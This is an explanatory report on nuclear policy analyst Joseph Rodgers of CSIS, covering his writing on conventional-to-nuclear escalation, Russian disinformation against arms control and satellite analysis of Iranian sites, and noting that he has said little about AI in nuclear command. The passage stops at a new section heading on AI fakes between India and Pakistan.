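# Joseph Rodgers on AI, nuclear command and escalation risk

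## Who is Joseph Rodgers, and what has he written that bears on AI and nuclear weapons?

Joseph Rodgers is a nuclear policy analyst in Washington. He is deputy director and senior fellow of the Project on Nuclear Issues (PONI) at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan, non-profit policy research organisation. CSIS lists his research areas as the nuclear non-proliferation regime (the treaties and inspections meant to keep more states from acquiring nuclear weapons), US nuclear modernization and open-source intelligence (analysis of public or commercially available material such as satellite images). It does not list AI among them. The senior fellow title appears to be recent, since author notes on CSIS articles as late as September 2026 still describe him as a fellow.

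Rodgers trained as an arms control specialist. He has a BA in politics from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and an MA in nonproliferation and terrorism from the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. He interned at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and, while a graduate student, worked as a research assistant at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. He is now a PhD student in biodefense at George Mason University.

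CSIS launched PONI, the programme Rodgers helps to run, in 2003, according to the introduction to *On the Horizon* (2025), by Ahmed, Badu and colleagues. That volume, with twenty authors from what PONI calls the next generation, is typical of the programme's efforts to bring younger people into the nuclear field. PONI also publishes its own staff's research and holds conferences. The theme of CSIS's *PONI 2026 Fall Conference* (2026) was a nuclear order under strain, in the year that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic arsenals, expired. In January 2025 PONI held a public debate about AI in nuclear command, and its director, Heather Williams, gave the opening remarks (CSIS, *PONI Live Debate*, 2025). Rodgers's own part in PONI's work on AI remains to be established.

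### Nuclear command, and where AI could enter it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. In the United States, satellites first detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, and ground radars track the missile later in its flight. Officers at warning centres then assess whether the launch is real, how many missiles are in the air and where they are heading. They brief the president, who alone can order nuclear use. If the president gives the order, the military confirms that it is authentic and sends it in code to missile crews, submarines and bombers. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, which leaves the president minutes to decide.

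AI in this chain has its own specialist literature, including a technical primer by Mishra and Reiner (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). People mean different things by AI in nuclear command and control. Some mean processing sensor data, where software trained on past examples would help to tell a missile plume from a fire or a flash of reflected sunlight. Others mean decision support, where programs combine reports from many sources, estimate what an adversary is doing and perhaps suggest responses. A person still chooses, but uses information that software has helped to assemble. Automated launch differs from both because a system would issue or carry out the order without a person approving it.

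Less dramatic uses of AI can still do harm. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI spread across the command chain may create false confidence in the information leaders act on. It proposes a review that covers NC3 and the conventional platforms, intelligence systems and computer networks around it. One example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses image-recognition models on surveillance imagery. Its output could affect what a president believes about an enemy's movements, even though Maven is not a nuclear system.

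This matters for the safeguard that officials invoke most often, a human in the loop, which means that a person must take or approve a decision before a system acts on it. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 calls for this in nuclear decisions. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to initiate a nuclear launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites both as barriers to fully autonomous nuclear decisions. Neither does much about sensor processing or decision support, since a president who orders a launch because of a false warning is still in the loop. Some of the 32 experts interviewed for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, raised the same concern, that the rule may be necessary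 but insufficient.

Rodgers's own subject is closer to an older idea, the firebreak, which is the recognised line between conventional and nuclear war that leaders hesitate to cross. PONI's account in CSIS's *Surveillance, Situational Awareness, and Warning at the Conventional-Strategic Interface* ties this line to the past physical separation between nuclear warning systems and the systems that supported conventional fighting. The warning systems worked at long range, from outside the adversary's territory, and offered little help to anyone planning a first strike. An enemy in a conventional war had little reason to attack them, because doing so would not have weakened the conventional forces it faced and would have signalled a nuclear attack. Sensors and software that serve both kinds of war weaken that reason for restraint, and AI could affect the firebreak in this way even if it were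 never involved in launch orders.

### Publications, 2020 to 2026

The older items in CSIS's listings are mostly joint work on US policy. In December 2020 Rodgers and Rebecca Hersman published a brief on whether US warhead programmes amount to building "new" nuclear weapons. In June 2021 they published a commentary on the anxieties around the Biden administration's nuclear policy. In February 2023 Rodgers, Williams and Jess Link published a report on how to make nuclear disarmament irreversible. That May, he, Williams, Kelsey Hartigan and Reja Younis examined possible futures for extended deterrence, the US promise to protect allies with its nuclear forces, and found a credibility problem in every one. In July 2023 he and six others wrote a collection of responses to *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, a book on deterrence. His first solo piece in the listings, "Information Pollution and What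 It Means for Arms Control" (January 2024), is about Russian disinformation. CSIS's summaries of these six pieces do not mention AI.

Rodgers co-wrote two more pieces in September 2025. One, a commentary with Williams that CSIS lists under 8 September, was about the military parade at which China displayed a full nuclear triad (weapons launched from land, sea and air). The other was a CSIS chapter with Williams and Elizabeth Kos on the growing role of nuclear weapons in modern war. *Returning to an Era of Competition and Nuclear Risk* discusses the blurring of conventional and nuclear conflict and lists "unprecedented technological change" among the new challenges for deterrence, but does not name AI.

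Rodgers is the sole author of two chapters in *Strategic Trends 2025*, the November 2025 PONI assessment by Adamopoulos and colleagues. One surveys the United States, and the other, which closes the volume, covers how governments have imagined the paths to nuclear use. He doesn't mention AI in either. In the first, he mentions command, control and communications systems once, among the things the US modernization programme will refurbish. In the second, he discusses missile warning and the coded locks on weapons, which are both part of nuclear command, but he treats them as part of the history of Cold War safeguards. His only credit in *On the Horizon*, published a month later, is the contributors' thanks for proofreading and feedback.

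The first 2026 piece on his list is a solo commentary from March on the possibility that President Trump would seize Iran's nuclear stockpile. In April he and Williams wrote a commentary on US options for the Iranian programme, and in July he wrote with two China specialists about a Chinese missile test. *Risks of Racing*, an August report by Williams, Rodgers and Adamopoulos, covers how Russia and China would respond to four scenarios of US and British nuclear buildup; its summary does not mention AI. The list also includes a September analysis of satellite images of an Iranian tunnel complex.

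In this record, AI appears only in the two collections, in passages written by other people. A search for Rodgers's name together with AI or NC3 finds no article, event or interview in which he discusses AI or makes nuclear command his subject. His CSIS page lists three podcast episodes for 2026, and a podcast is a likelier place for a passing opinion than a formal report. But CSIS notes that the episode on the Chinese test is a text-to-speech reading of the written commentary. The search could have missed an answer to an audience question or a stray line in an older report, since neither would appear in a title or summary, but it is much less likely to have missed a worked-out position on AI in nuclear command.

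### Iran's tunnels and China's missile test

Journalists consult Rodgers mainly about Iran. Of the 44 news items that CSIS counts on his page, the eight most recent, from July to September 2026, all concern Iranian nuclear sites or material. Most of the eight concern Pickaxe Mountain, an underground complex two kilometres south of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In July 2026 Trump said that the United States might soon strike it. Israeli intelligence had reportedly told Washington that Iran had moved centrifuges, which enrich uranium, into the mountain the previous autumn.

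In CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), Rodgers, Douglas Comstock and Joseph S. Bermudez Jr. used satellite images to check as much of this as they could. They relied mainly on six years of radar images from the Sentinel-1 satellites, which work at night and through cloud. The radar sends pulses to the ground and measures how strongly they return. Flat, undisturbed desert looks dark, while walls, buildings and graded roads look bright, so comparing images over time shows where people have been at work. The three analysts paired the radar with optical images from Sentinel-2, then checked the result against sharper commercial images from July and August 2026.

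They found heavy construction from 2020 to April 2024, less activity until January 2026, and after that more road activity than at any earlier time in the site's history. In the last period, radar returns rose along every road while the amount of bare soil fell, which suggests vehicles, materials and hard surfaces on ground with no fresh digging. The commercial images are consistent with this, showing new concrete on the roads and tunnel entrances and shrinking piles of excavated rock. The analysts concluded that Iran had probably moved from excavation to building inside the mountain.

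They wrote that the images could neither confirm nor refute the Israeli claim about centrifuges. They doubted that enrichment was under way, because construction was continuing and they saw no extra internal security and no vehicles other than construction traffic. They left open whether Iran meant the site for assembling centrifuges, for enrichment or for weapons-related work such as metallurgy. They were also cautious about outside estimates that the site is 80 to 100 metres deep. Those estimates rest on the volume of excavated rock, which is about the same whether a tunnel runs down, up or sideways. The depth matters because the heaviest US conventional bomb can reportedly penetrate about 60 metres. They concluded that repeated bombing is unsustainable and that only a verifiable diplomatic settlement is likely to last.

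The article does not discuss AI, but it is good evidence of how Rodgers and his co-authors treat sensor data. They separate what an image shows from what they infer from it, and they state the limits of those inferences. Anyone assessing AI-processed missile warning would want to do the same, though Rodgers has not applied the approach there himself.

Rodgers, Lin and Li were similarly cautious in their July commentary, *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement* (2026). On 6 July 2026 China had fired a submarine-launched missile some 7,300 kilometres from the South China Sea into the Pacific, its first such launch into international open waters. They declined to say whether it was a JL-2 or a JL-3, because the two differ visibly only in size and the official photographs, taken over open water, show nothing to measure against. They were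 readier to judge the politics, pointing out that the test, which China called routine, fell on the day Australia signed a defence treaty with Fiji and during US-led naval exercises. They criticised the short notice China gave because others might misread a test launch, which is as near as Rodgers's 2026 writing comes to discussing nuclear warning. This commentary, too, does not mention AI, and neither does the description of *Unpacking China's Recent SLBM Test into the Pacific* (2026), a CSIS event at which Rodgers discussed the launch a week later.

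### Telling his views from his colleagues'

Other people at CSIS write about AI, and their views are easily mistaken for Rodgers's. In the foreword to *Strategic Trends 2025*, Pranay Vaddi, a non-resident associate of PONI, warns that automation may bring unpredictable risks in conflicts between nuclear-armed states, especially if humans leave the decision loop. Andrew Fishberg wrote the chapter on AI in arms control in *On the Horizon*. CSIS's *Nuclear Decisionmaking Benchmark*, which examines how AI models reason about nuclear choices, belongs to the Futures Lab, a separate programme.

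Even a colleague's description of Rodgers's work can mislead. Adamopoulos, Doreen Horschig and Younis, introducing *Strategic Trends 2025*, present his closing chapter as a study of the eroding firebreak and of how integrating nuclear and conventional systems may open new routes to escalation. Rodgers does not use the word firebreak in the chapter or analyse the integration of systems. He writes about the broader subject of conventional wars that turn nuclear. Someone who read only the introduction could reason that integrated systems run on software, that the software will include AI, and that Rodgers has therefore warned about AI, but the last two claims would be the reader's own inferences.

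An acknowledgement is even weaker evidence of Rodgers's views. Thanks for proofreading and feedback show that he read at least some of a manuscript, but not which chapters he read or whether he agreed with them. His feedback may have been an objection that the author ignored. Joint authorship is better evidence because he put his name to the text, though it doesn't show which author an idea came from. The best sources for his views in his own words are the works published under his name alone: the 2024 essay on disinformation, the two 2025 chapters and the March 2026 commentary on Iran.

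## How does Rodgers think a conventional war could turn nuclear?

Rodgers mainly thinks a conventional war could turn nuclear because a government chose to escalate. A nuclear-armed state that was losing a conventional war, or wanted to end one on its own terms, might use a nuclear weapon to shock its opponent into stopping. He describes this in "Perceptions and Paths for Nuclear Use", his closing chapter in *Strategic Trends 2025*, the PONI volume by Adamopoulos and colleagues. He examines what governments fear and how their fears shape policy, but does not estimate how likely such a choice is.

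### From surprise attack to a war that escalates

In the early Cold War, Americans mostly feared a "bolt from the blue", a Soviet surprise attack that would destroy US nuclear forces before they could be used. Pearl Harbor had made the idea vivid, and John F. Kennedy made it an election issue by campaigning on an alleged "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The United States responded with forces that could survive such an attack, including missiles in hardened silos, submarines on constant patrol and, for a time, bombers always in the air. In the 1970s it added systems to detect and track missile launches, so that a president could fire US missiles before the Soviet ones landed.

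Governments also feared accidents and unauthorised use. Rodgers counts at least 32 accidents with US nuclear weapons since 1950, including one in which a Titan II missile exploded in Arkansas after a repair worker dropped a wrench. Engineers redesigned warheads so that detonating one of the conventional explosives inside would not cause a nuclear explosion. They also fitted some weapons with coded locks, so the military could protect its weapons by dispersing them without giving local commanders the power to use them.

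Rodgers thinks that fear of a conventional war escalating has overtaken both. His main evidence is Russia's conduct in its war in Ukraine. Vladimir Putin and senior officers have repeatedly threatened to use nuclear weapons to limit Western support for Kyiv, and analysts have long debated whether Russia has a doctrine of "escalate to de-escalate", meaning limited nuclear use to force an end to a war. Rodgers acknowledges that scholars disagree about when Russia would do this, but he considers it beyond dispute that it could. He is less definite about China, citing uncertainty about the growth of its arsenal and a possible move towards launching on warning of an attack.

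A country's ability to use nuclear weapons and its threats to do so are weak evidence that it intends to. Lachlan MacKenzie, who wrote about Russia for the same volume, infers from the country's past behaviour that its threshold for nuclear use is higher than its threats suggest, and he expects the risk to stay low in the near term. His view is compatible with Rodgers's, since a government can reasonably prepare for an unlikely disaster, but it is a reason not to read Rodgers's chapter as a prediction.

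Rodgers, Heather Williams and Elizabeth Kos had described the danger more broadly two months earlier, in a chapter for CSIS's *War and the Modern Battlefield* (2025). They worry that other nuclear states will conclude from the war in Ukraine that nuclear threats delay Western intervention. Such states might then make threats early, before a crisis or as cover for a conventional attack, rather than as a last resort. They also argue that battlefield nuclear weapons lower the threshold for nuclear use. One of their examples is China's DF-21 missile, which can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) describes such dual-capable missiles as part of China's effort to keep opposing forces out of its region. Rodgers, Williams and Kos warn of "miscalculation and accidental escalation" but don't explain how such a mistake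 would happen.

### What Rodgers would do about it

His recommendations begin with theatre nuclear forces, the weapons meant for a regional war. Rodgers puts Russia's stock of non-strategic weapons at 1,477, roughly ten times what the United States has available for NATO. He worries that Russia might use a small weapon if it believed the United States had no proportionate reply. He therefore supports a new nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile, the SLCM-N, and a larger role for dual-capable aircraft, which can carry either conventional or nuclear bombs. Kennedy's policy of flexible response, whose history Rodgers gives in his other chapter, followed the same logic. Kennedy's planners wanted a range of responses because Eisenhower's threat to answer any major attack with massive retaliation was hard to believe when the provocation was small.

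Rodgers also lists sending Ukraine military aid in small quantities, instead of all at once, among the steps the United States has already taken to prevent nuclear use. This is in tension with his joint chapter. If gradual aid kept Russia from escalating, it may also have taught other governments that nuclear threats slow aid down, which could encourage threats in the next war. Rodgers doesn't address this dilemma for his approach.

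Rodgers says that President Trump's challenges to the principles of alliance have led NATO members to doubt the US commitment to defend them. He welcomes the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, in which Britain and France agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces, but notes that European diplomats doubt whether it will last politically and whether the two arsenals suit the task.

Rodgers had worked on this problem before, when he co-wrote *Alternative Nuclear Futures* (2023) with three others. Williams, Hartigan and colleagues held three workshops for that project, funded by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Experts at the first identified eleven trends and voted on which would most affect the US promise to protect its allies. The team took the top two, growing adversary arsenals and poor coordination among allies, and combined high and low values of each to make four scenarios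 for 2032. Participants in the later workshops assessed the risks.

Williams and colleagues judged the risk of escalation highest if Russia and China had strong arsenals and US alliances were weak. In that scenario, the two countries use nuclear and dual-capable weapons to back regional aggression, crises may break out at the same time, and allies who fail to coordinate may draw one another into them. The team considered this scenario both the most likely and the worst. In the scenarios where Russian and Chinese nuclear growth stalls, they expected competition to shift to conventional and "gray zone" conflict, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. The results depend on expert judgement and on the two trends the team chose, so they cannot show how much alliance unity would reduce the risk.

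The worst scenario also contains a rare reference to AI in work published under Rodgers's name. The only detail is that China uses AI, quantum computing and small satellites in its modernization, and the authors do not link this to escalation.

Rodgers emphasizes diplomacy most. He wants the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to jointly declare that nobody can win a nuclear war or should fight one. He mistakenly writes that the five have said this only at working level. In January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, they affirmed the same principle in a joint statement in their leaders' names, so a new declaration would renew an existing pledge. He also wants governments to work harder to prevent or end wars, which he calls "the only surefire way to prevent this pathway to nuclear use". Arms control has since become harder. After New START expired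 in February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that limits on Russia and the United States alone could no longer provide stability and that future agreements must be multilateral, according to a bibliography from the Center for Global Security Research (2026). China has repeatedly refused US attempts to open such talks.

The last section of Rodgers's chapter is titled "The Importance of Integration", which may be one source of the confusion about its subject. He uses "integration" to mean using modernization, alliances and diplomacy together. He does not mean conventional-nuclear integration, in which conventional and nuclear forces share bases, sensors or networks.

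### Two rivals and a $1.7 trillion error

In his chapter on the United States in the same volume, Rodgers explains why he thinks the present arsenal may not be enough. Officials designed the modernization programme around 2010, before China's buildup and before the full extent of Russia's became clear. The country now faces two nuclear rivals with new kinds of weapons. Russia is developing Poseidon, an underwater drone that could carry a nuclear warhead to a coastal target. China has experimented with sending warheads on an orbital path, which makes early warning harder. Rodgers cites a bipartisan congressional commission that concluded in 2023 that the existing programme is necessary but insufficient. He expects changes to concentrate on theatre forces, though he writes only that the United States "may need to consider" developing and fielding more of them.

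Rodgers's chapter wrongly says that the United States will spend $1.7 trillion on modernization over the next decade. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) puts the ten-year cost of all US nuclear forces, including operating them, at $946 billion. Modernization accounts for about $460 billion of that, made up of $309 billion for delivery systems and their weapons, $72 billion for the weapons laboratories and $79 billion for command, communications and early warning. A further $129 billion allows for costs above the budgeted amounts. The $946 billion leaves out an 81 per cent overrun on the Sentinel, a new land-based missile, as Landay reported for Reuters, but that overrun could not account for a difference of more than $750 billion.

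The figure probably comes from a thirty-year estimate. The Congressional Budget Office's 2017 report *Approaches for Managing the Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2017 to 2046* put the cost of those forces at $1.2 trillion in constant dollars, including about $400 billion for modernization. The Arms Control Association's *CBO*, a news article on the estimate, projected that inflation would bring the total close to $1.7 trillion, most of it for operating the forces. Rodgers, Williams and Kos use the same number in their joint chapter without saying what period it covers. The mistake barely affects Rodgers's argument, which depends on what the weapons are for, but repeating the figure would mislead readers.

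The strategic argument is more open to dispute. The Federation of American Scientists questions whether a "two nuclear peer problem" exists in the form Washington usually describes, since deterring two nuclear adversaries is not necessarily a new kind of problem. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) casts doubt on the benefits of a buildup. It argues that if larger numbers bring power, the United States is poorly prepared for the arms race that would follow, and if they do not, a buildup gains it nothing and may start the race anyway. Rodgers has a partial reply, because he writes of a "perceived" imbalance and the fears it causes. Even if numbers have little military value, they may matter to allies who believe in them. New America's *Future Proofing U.S. Nuclear Policy* describes how the sea-launched missile that Rodgers supports could reduce risk in some futures and increase it in others.

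Rodgers's later work also complicates the case for new weapons. For *Risks of Racing*, which the British Foreign Office funded, Williams and colleagues used historical sources and expert workshops to judge how Moscow and Beijing would see four US and British buildups. They found both governments unlikely to give up their own programmes, because of domestic pressures and long distrust of the United States, which makes it less likely that American restraint would lead to restraint elsewhere. But they found that Russia and China may see some weapons as more escalatory than others, so a missile that fills a gap in US forces could still make a crisis worse.

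### Escalation that nobody chose

The accidents Rodgers describes are malfunctions, human errors and unauthorised acts, and in his account a conventional war turns nuclear by deliberate choice. Neither category obviously covers inadvertent escalation, in which one side takes a step that it doesn't expect the other to see as escalatory. An authorised and successful strike on a radar would be an example if the general who ordered it didn't know that the radar also warns of nuclear attack.

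His colleague Reja Younis discusses this problem in the chapter before his, applying two earlier ideas to drones. The political scientist Barry Posen argued that conventional attacks on nuclear forces create pressure to escalate, and Rebecca Hersman described "wormhole escalation", in which a conflict jumps from a low level to a strategic one without passing through the steps between. In June 2025 Ukraine used 117 small drones to attack Russian air bases, damaging or destroying a significant number of strategic bombers. A month earlier, India and Pakistan had used drones for surveillance and attack deep inside each other's territory. Younis argues that a drone sent only to observe could look like the start of an attack on a command centre or a missile silo.

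Neither crisis went nuclear. Younis argues that Russia held back because its submarines and land-based missiles survived, so it did not have to use its weapons or lose them. The case supports the view that nuclear deterrence can withstand a conventional attack on nuclear forces. It is weaker evidence about attacks on warning or command systems, because a government that could no longer see an attack coming, or was unsure its orders would get through, could not be as confident that its remaining weapons would be of use. Younis warns that successes like these may make leaders overconfident.

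Pranay Vaddi, who was the senior arms control official on Joe Biden's National Security Council, writes in his foreword to the volume that he expects automated drones, cyber weapons and long-range conventional missiles to pressure governments to use nuclear weapons before an enemy can disable them. He also sees a danger in placing important conventional and nuclear facilities side by side. The introduction to *On the Horizon*, which CSIS (2025) published a month later, includes AI among the technologies that shorten decision times and blur the line between conventional and nuclear operations. Both texts give the views of Rodgers's colleagues rather than his own.

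A hypothetical example, not taken from Rodgers, shows how shared equipment could raise the risk of nuclear war. China and the United States are fighting a conventional war over Taiwan. American satellites that watch for a nuclear attack also detect the conventional missiles China fires at ships and air bases, which helps missile defences intercept some of them. A Chinese commander disables one of the satellites so that more missiles will get through. Beijing sees this as an ordinary conventional operation, much like jamming a radar. Officers in Washington see a gap in their nuclear warning, which they would also expect to see just before a nuclear strike. The president disperses the bombers as a precaution. Chinese officers then see American nuclear forces on the move and wonder whether their own nuclear forces are about to be attacked.

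Suppose, with invented numbers, that the president initially sees a 1 per cent chance that China is preparing a nuclear strike, and that China would disable the satellite nine times in ten if it were. If the satellite gave only nuclear warning, China would have little reason to attack it in a purely conventional war and might do so one time in a hundred. Losing the satellite would then raise the chance of a coming nuclear strike to about 48 per cent. If the satellite also helped to shoot down conventional missiles, China might attack it three times in ten in a conventional war, and its loss would raise the chance of a nuclear strike to only about 3 per cent. But the president would be about sixteen times as likely to face that loss. Sharing the satellite between nuclear and conventional missions therefore makes its loss more likely and more ambiguous, and 3 per cent is still high enough for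 a president to put nuclear forces on alert.

### The case for combining conventional and nuclear forces

Many defence planners think that conventional and nuclear forces deter better together. A 2026 US defence department statement, reproduced by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), gives conventional forces the main task of convincing China that it cannot achieve its aims by force. Nuclear forces are to be "a credible backstop to that denial strategy, not a substitute for it". The reasoning is that an adversary who expects to fail in a conventional war may be tempted to use nuclear weapons, so the United States must be ready for both. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2026) also argues that no amount of conventional strength removes the need to deter nuclear escalation. Equipment shared by conventional and nuclear forces may even discourage attacks, but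 only if a commander knows, for example, that a satellite gives nuclear warning, and thinks the danger of attacking it outweighs the military gain.

Much of this is an argument for joint planning, which does not require shared satellites or networks. A military can prepare its conventional forces to fight under nuclear threat and still keep its nuclear warning systems separate from conventional ones. Separate systems cost more money and lack the resilience of spreading one task over many satellites.

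Rodgers doesn't discuss shared equipment, so he doesn't answer the case for it. He largely agrees with the advocates of integration about planning. He says deterrence depends on conventional forces and allied coordination as well as nuclear weapons. He, Williams and Kos want officers who work almost entirely on conventional war to learn how nuclear weapons could change it.

Two of his recommendations could nonetheless make misreading more likely. Rodgers wants NATO to expand its force of dual-capable aircraft, which look much the same on radar whether they carry conventional or nuclear bombs. He presents them as a signal of NATO's readiness and does not discuss how Russia might interpret their take-off during a war. In the joint chapter, he and his co-authors also suggest exploring cyber and electronic warfare to "disrupt and degrade an adversary's ability to escalate conflict". If such an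 attack reached a network that also carried nuclear orders, the other side's officers would be in the same position as the Americans who lost their satellite.

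## How does Rodgers think false information weakens nuclear restraint?

Rodgers thinks false information weakens nuclear restraint by damaging arms control. Arms control treaties need political support, and they work only if governments can present evidence of cheating that people will believe. Rodgers (2024) argued in *Information Pollution and What It Means for Arms Control*, a CSIS essay published that January, that Russia had spent a decade undermining both. Of the three Russian campaigns he examined, only the one over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty concerned nuclear weapons, so the other two, on chemical and biological weapons, bear on nuclear arms control by analogy. None of the three concerned a leader deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon.

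### Three Russian campaigns

On 7 April 2018 Syrian forces dropped gas cylinders on homes in Douma, killing between 40 and 70 people. Russian and Syrian officials and state media denied there had been a chemical attack and put out several contradictory stories. Fake and automated accounts spread these stories, blamed jihadists and attacked the reputation of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. Bloggers, academics and well-known Americans later repeated some of the claims. The OPCW's final report, published almost eleven months after the attack, found evidence of chlorine but not of nerve agents. In October 2019 WikiLeaks published reports by two people who disputed its findings. An investigation concluded that both had misrepresented their connection to the OPCW's work on Douma, but claims of a cover-up still reached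 mainstream media.

Rodgers says the campaign eroded the convention, but his evidence is thin. He thinks the false stories had little effect at first and dominated weeks later, once the large news outlets had moved on. He cites a finding that supporters of the Syrian president wrote six of the ten most-retweeted posts about Douma, but it covers 10 to 16 April, which is too early to show what happened weeks later. The campaign also failed to win over the governments that mattered most, since the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites a week after the attack. In June the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks, which gave it more authority than it had before Douma. Rodgers reports the vote but does not consider that it counts against his conclusion.

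From October 2021 to December 2022, Russia claimed that the United States was developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. One Russian general said a probable aim was an agent that would infect only certain ethnic groups. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency funds work at laboratories in Ukraine, but on biosafety, disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. China joined Russia in expressing concern about American "military biological activities" before the invasion of Ukraine, and right-wing commentators, including Tucker Carlson and Steve Bannon, repeated the claim to American audiences. Russia also raised the claim at the United Nations and, in June 2022, called for formal consultations under the Biological Weapons Convention, which ended in September without a formal conclusion.

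Rodgers thinks the agency's fact sheets and videos failed because fewer people shared them and many Americans did not believe them. He does not say how quickly the agency replied. The agency was defending itself, and no influential outsider vouched for it. Rodgers infers that the campaign damaged trust in the convention. That is plausible, but the inconclusive consultations are ambiguous evidence because they could mean either that Russia failed to persuade other members or that the convention, which has no inspectors of its own, could not conclusively reject a baseless charge.

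The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States began raising concerns with Russia about a new Russian missile, the 9M729, in 2013 and formally accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. Russian officials denied that the missile existed, then admitted in 2017 that it did but said its range was legal. They also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with a missile defence system in Romania. They made these claims in meetings and through state media, without the kind of online campaign used over Douma. The United States did not publish a detailed case until November 2018, more than four years after its accusation, because it wanted to protect its intelligence sources. By then it had announced that it would withdraw from the treaty.

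Russia's denials are Rodgers's best example of how a false story can benefit from official secrecy, but they are a poor example of one destroying a treaty. NATO's foreign ministers declared Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty in December 2018, so the denials had not persuaded the allies who mattered most. The United States left because it believed Russia was cheating. To show that the denials contributed to the treaty's collapse, Rodgers would need reason to think Russia would have given up the missile if Washington had proved its case sooner.

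### Findings and remedies

Rodgers concludes that the attacker has the advantage in disinformation. Russia can try dozens of stories and repeat whichever catches on, while the United States has to stick to the facts and usually replies late. He also finds that false stories are most effective when influential Americans repeat them, and that they make both compliance and cheating harder to prove.

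More hopefully, Rodgers finds that open-source investigators, who work from public material, can counter false information. Bellingcat, one such group, used photographs and videos on social media to find roughly where the Douma cylinders had landed. It tentatively concluded that a helicopter had dropped chlorine. The *New York Times* published its own visual reconstruction in June 2018, eight months before the OPCW's final report.

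The cases don't fully support some of these findings. Rodgers says that American voices amplified the disinformation in all three cases, but he names none who repeated Russia's claims about the INF Treaty. He also credits open-source investigators with a crucial role in all three, but describes their work only in the Douma case.

Rodgers acknowledges a deeper problem, that the effects of disinformation are hard to determine and a story can reach many people without changing policy. Most of his evidence is about how widely stories spread. Better evidence would be a case in which a government changed its vote, refused an inspection or rejected a true accusation because it believed a false story, but he doesn't give one.

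He makes four recommendations:

- The United States should "defend forward", a phrase from military cyber strategy, by disrupting disinformation campaigns early while protecting critical infrastructure.
- It should declassify intelligence more readily, as the Biden administration did before Russia invaded Ukraine.
- Future arms control agreements should include a commission or other channel for complaints about disinformation, and claims made outside it could count as violations.
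- The government should give open-source investigators a role in arms control, with more sponsorship and public training.

The INF case supports the recommendation on declassification well, but the proposed complaints channel is more doubtful. A rule against making claims outside the channel might have stopped Washington from publishing its evidence in 2018, and a government willing to build a banned missile would probably ignore the rule. The INF Treaty already had a commission for compliance disputes, which met over the Russian missile in 2016 and soon stalled. Government sponsorship of open-source investigators could also backfire, because people trust them partly for their independence, and government money would let Moscow dismiss them as it dismissed the Pentagon's fact sheets.

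### When open-source evidence is wrong

Rodgers had been more wary of open-source analysts in 2023, when he wrote a short response to Amy Zegart's chapter in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*. Williams (2023) introduced the collection containing that response in *Next Generation Reactions*, and cited the response as a warning that open-source intelligence is increasingly vulnerable to "poisoning". Rodgers's own word was "polluting", and he mostly meant honest mistakes by analysts whose work looks more credible than it is, rather than false evidence planted by an enemy, as "poisoning" suggests.

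In one of his examples, from 2011, Phillip Karber and a group of Georgetown students claimed that Chinese tunnels could hide up to 3,000 nuclear weapons. The students had started from a 1960s American projection and assumed steady growth since. Their estimate reached senior Pentagon officials and prompted a congressional hearing. Other analysts then checked the work and found serious errors, which Rodgers takes as evidence that the open-source community can correct itself. He also notes that US intelligence has a poor record on foreign nuclear programmes and has tended to overestimate them.

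Self-correction of this kind works because critics can examine the same genuine material. If the images were forged, it would be harder, and analysts would have to compare pictures from several suppliers or different kinds of sensor. Rodgers and his co-authors later made such comparisons at Pickaxe Mountain, though they were not looking for forgeries.

In 2023 he suggested that the government consider allowing sales of sharper satellite images, since the law then barred images with a resolution finer than 25 centimetres. He also suggested that it encourage common standards, share some of the intelligence agencies' methods and hold training workshops.

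The two texts differ on who should make the final check on information. In 2023 Rodgers followed Zegart in describing intelligence agencies as "verifiers of last resort", who check what outsiders publish. By 2024 he thought the public trusted government too little for that, and hoped that open-source investigators could help fill the gap. He does not address whom a sceptical public should finally trust if agencies are needed to catch amateurs' mistakes and investigators are needed because people distrust officials.

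Rodgers also does not mention AI-generated images or text in his 2023 response, although Zegart had raised the problem. She imagined a fake video of a foreign leader discussing a secret nuclear programme, which would leave doubts even after the leader denied it. The only AI he mentions is machine learning, which he lists among open-source analysts' tools.

Rodgers's most direct known statement on AI comes in the last paragraph of the 2024 essay. He expects "artificial general intelligence (AGI) such as ChatGPT" to help campaigns draft hundreds of false stories, and says deepfakes (realistic AI-made forgeries) of political leaders could make political crises worse. He probably meant generative AI, since AGI usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual work, which ChatGPT did not, but his prediction does not depend on the label. The prediction is about propaganda and politics,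 and he does not extend it to nuclear use.

AI can also help people deny real events, as Russia did after Douma. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Mahsa Alimardani and Afsaneh Rigot (2026) begin with the US strikes that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. They argue that generative AI lets every side in a war create lasting doubt about documented facts.

### AI fakes between India and Pakistan

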